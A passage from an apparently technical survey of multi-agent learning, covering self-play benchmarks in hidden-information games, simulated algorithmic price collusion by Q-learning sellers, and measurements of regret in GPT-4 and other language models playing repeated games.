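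The experiments compared seven algorithms on five games: liar's dice, and four versions of noughts and crosses or 3×3 Hex in which players can't see the opponent's moves. Each game has millions of distinguishable situations but is small enough for exploitability to be computed exactly. Exploitability is half the duality gap, which is what a perfect opponent would win per game on average when playing each side half the time. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, an exploitability of 0.1 in a game without draws means the perfect opponent wins 55% of games.

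Each algorithm was tested on every game with 50 parameter settings and three random seeds per setting, and its best five settings were then rerun with ten new seeds each, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps. PPO, MMD and PPG, all policy-gradient methods, performed about equally well, and none of the other four algorithms beat them. The double-oracle method had a median exploitability of at least 0.98 on the four board games, which means a perfect opponent would nearly always beat it. The neural version of CFR, the algorithm closest to a regret minimiser, was uncompetitive in all five games.

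Regret minimisation can still work in these games. A tabular variant of CFR, given a full description of the game, reached an exploitability of about 0.001 or less on all four board games in 512 iterations. The poor result came from one attempt to approximate CFR with neural networks. Rudolph and colleagues warn that they tested only one version of each alternative, and that longer training might change the ranking.

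The entropy bonus mattered a great deal. The best coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries default to between 0 and 0.01. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on three of the same games, training on about four million games per run. IPPO's exploitability was:

| Strength of regularisation | Hidden-move Hex | Hidden-move noughts and crosses | Liar's dice |
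|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.173 |
| 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.105 | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 0.126 | 0.132 | 0.115 |
| 0.2 | 0.226 | 0.179 | 0.182 |

Loose clipping was similarly harmful in hidden-move Hex, where raising the clipping parameter from 0.02 to 0.2 increased IPPO's exploitability from 0.123 to 0.209. Fan and Farina's method averages over the actions players might take later instead of relying on the ones they took. Its exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of the tuned baselines, but its critic uses all players' hidden information during training, so the method isn't an independent learner.

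The U-shape in the table fits the theory of regularised Hedge, where too small a bonus lets play drift outwards and too large a one moves the equilibrium. *NashPG* (2025) found the same pattern for three regularised methods in small poker games. Rewarding closeness to a reference policy, and resetting the reference to the current policy from time to time, allows a large bonus without the bias. Convergence proofs exist for idealised versions of this method, but they assume, among other things, that the players solve each regularised game exactly before resetting. The proofs don't cover neural networks with finite training, although NashPG showed no divergence in the tests.

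Reddi and colleagues got a less favourable result for plain PPO. It tended to oscillate, although in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, it did better than uniform random play by a fair margin. Adding fictitious self-play helped in both Kuhn and Leduc, a slightly larger poker game, but the Leduc results still fell short of equilibrium. This ranking differs from Rudolph and colleagues' ranking. The fictitious-play method in the 2025 study used Q-learning, whereas Reddi and colleagues' method used PPO, and differences in the entropy bonus could matter too. Doing well in small poker games also depends on precise probabilities in a handful of situations, whereas doing well in the larger games depends on reasonable play in millions.

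Whether regularisation helps seems to depend on whether the game makes learners cycle. In *GARIP* (2026), a method with a moving reference policy had its advantage in games where naive self-play cycled. In a board game where naive self-play didn't cycle, it produced the policy that was hardest to exploit, and a new opponent trained to beat that policy won only 25% of games.

Exploration may be a bigger obstacle than the benchmarks suggest. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) notes that games like those in the 2025 comparison require little exploration, and introduces longer ones with rare rewards. Still, a self-play policy-gradient agent reached the top of the public one-on-one ladder in the strategy game Generals.io and stayed there for two months, according to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement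 Learning* (2026). The agent used no human demonstrations or population of past opponents. However, a ladder measures strength against the people and bots who play on it, not how exploitable an agent is.

### Sellers who learn to charge more

Competing sellers have mixed motives because each gains by undercutting the others, but all lose if everyone does. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated sellers who set prices by independent Q-learning. Recent prices form the state, so this is a Markov game. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), the sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price and appeared to reward high prices and punish low ones.

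Such punishment can be an equilibrium. For example, two sellers might face the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, with cooperation standing for a high price. Each prices high if both did so in the last round, and prices low otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.95, continuing to price high is worth 60. Undercutting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 24. High prices alone therefore don't contradict any convergence theorem.

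Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, doubt that the sellers learn to deter deviations by punishing them. They reproduced the high prices, then switched learning off and examined the learned policies. The apparent punishment deterred only a deviation that no profit-maximising seller would choose, and better deviations would have been profitable. When they paired sellers from separate runs, coordination fell by 80%, because each seller had adapted to its particular partner. The high prices lasted because neither seller tried a profitable deviation, so on this account the sellers are not at a Nash equilibrium.

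A simple example shows how this can happen without threats. Suppose each of two sellers sells $10-2p+p'$ units at price $p$ when the rival charges $p'$, and production is free. The competitive equilibrium price is 3.33. If the two sellers' experimental price changes happen to coincide, each sees its sales fall by only one unit for each unit of price, as if demand were $10-p$, and concludes that the best price is 5, which is also the price a cartel would choose. Both then earn 25 per round, but if one stayed at 5, the other could earn 28.1 by cutting its price to 3.75. Staying at 5 against such a rival therefore gives an external regret of 3.1 per round, so a regret minimiser that competes with every fixed price could not stay there.

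*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds high prices with even simpler sellers, who try random prices for a while, fit a demand curve that ignores the rival, and then charge what the curve recommends. This can happen even if the sellers do not synchronise their experiments. For Q-learning sellers, research reviewed in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) indicates that whether the algorithm learns from the profits that other prices would have earned determines whether prices end up competitive. This is roughly the difference between full and bandit feedback. With full feedback, a learner can notice a profitable price cut without trying it.

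The same review reports that margins at German petrol stations rose where both firms in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not where only one did. This fits the simulations, though it doesn't show which algorithm the stations used or why margins rose.

Q-learning sellers do not always hurt buyers. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), sellers set prices and also bid for advertising. Sellers who collude bid less, which lowers their costs, and for some parameter values their prices are below the competitive level.

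In other experiments, defecting takes many steps, so agents have to learn a whole policy for it. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues had two independent deep Q-learners collect apples on a grid, where either could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and became more aggressive when apples were scarce. Like the Q-learning sellers, these agents have no regret guarantee.

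### Language models

A language model can also play a repeated game if it is given the history of rewards as text and asked for its next move. Nobody designed these models to minimise regret, so their regret has to be measured. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured it for GPT-4, GPT-4o and three weaker models. The setting had a single state, and in the main tests the models received the rewards of all actions after each round, the conditions under which Hedge's guarantee holds. The prompt did not ask the models to minimise regret.

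No finite experiment can prove that regret is sublinear, so the group used two tests instead. One checks whether average regret falls in more than half of the rounds. The other fits total regret to a power of the number of rounds and counts an exponent below 1 as sublinear.

With random rewards, or rewards that followed a steady or periodic trend, most models passed, and GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than Hedge. Results over 500 rounds were weaker. On random rewards, the total regret of GPT-4o, which by then saw only the total for each action, grew with an exponent of about 0.85 in the number of rounds, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for Hedge. If those rates continued, GPT-4o would need about 100 times as many rounds to halve its average regret, and Hedge about six times as many.

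The models also played one another in six kinds of two-player game, including the prisoner's dilemma, and in 100 random games with three or four players. Their regret again grew sublinearly in most cases and was often lower than Hedge's. When asked to explain themselves, the models described adding up or averaging past rewards and then randomising, which is close to what Hedge does. Park and colleagues show that training on text by people who choose noisily could in theory produce a known low-regret algorithm, but they present this as a hypothesis, since the companies haven't published their training data.

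When the better action simply alternated from round to round, GPT-4 detected the pattern and did well. The researchers then added noise to the payoffs. The two actions still swapped roles every round, and soon the better one's payoff was above 9 and the other's was between 0 and 1. On this sequence, the researchers could not rule out that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grows linearly.

The other failure came from a sequence in which the rewards depend on the model's announced probabilities. The action the model favours gets a reward of 0 and the other gets 10. The two rewards sum to 10 in every round, so one of the actions averages at least 5. A model that is always certain of its choice gets no reward and has a regret of at least 5 per round. Hedge stays close to even odds, and its regret over 500 rounds is at most 0.26 per round. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo again failed both tests. These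 models date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may do better. However, good results on random rewards would not establish a regret guarantee, which has to hold on the worst sequence.

Park and colleagues propose training models directly for the worst case with a "regret-loss", which penalises a model's regret over many reward sequences and needs no labels for the correct action. For a single layer of self-attention, the basic component of a language model, they prove that minimising this loss can lead to follow-the-regularised-leader, the family of algorithms that includes Hedge. Transformers trained this way had sublinear regret on both sequences on which GPT-4 had failed.
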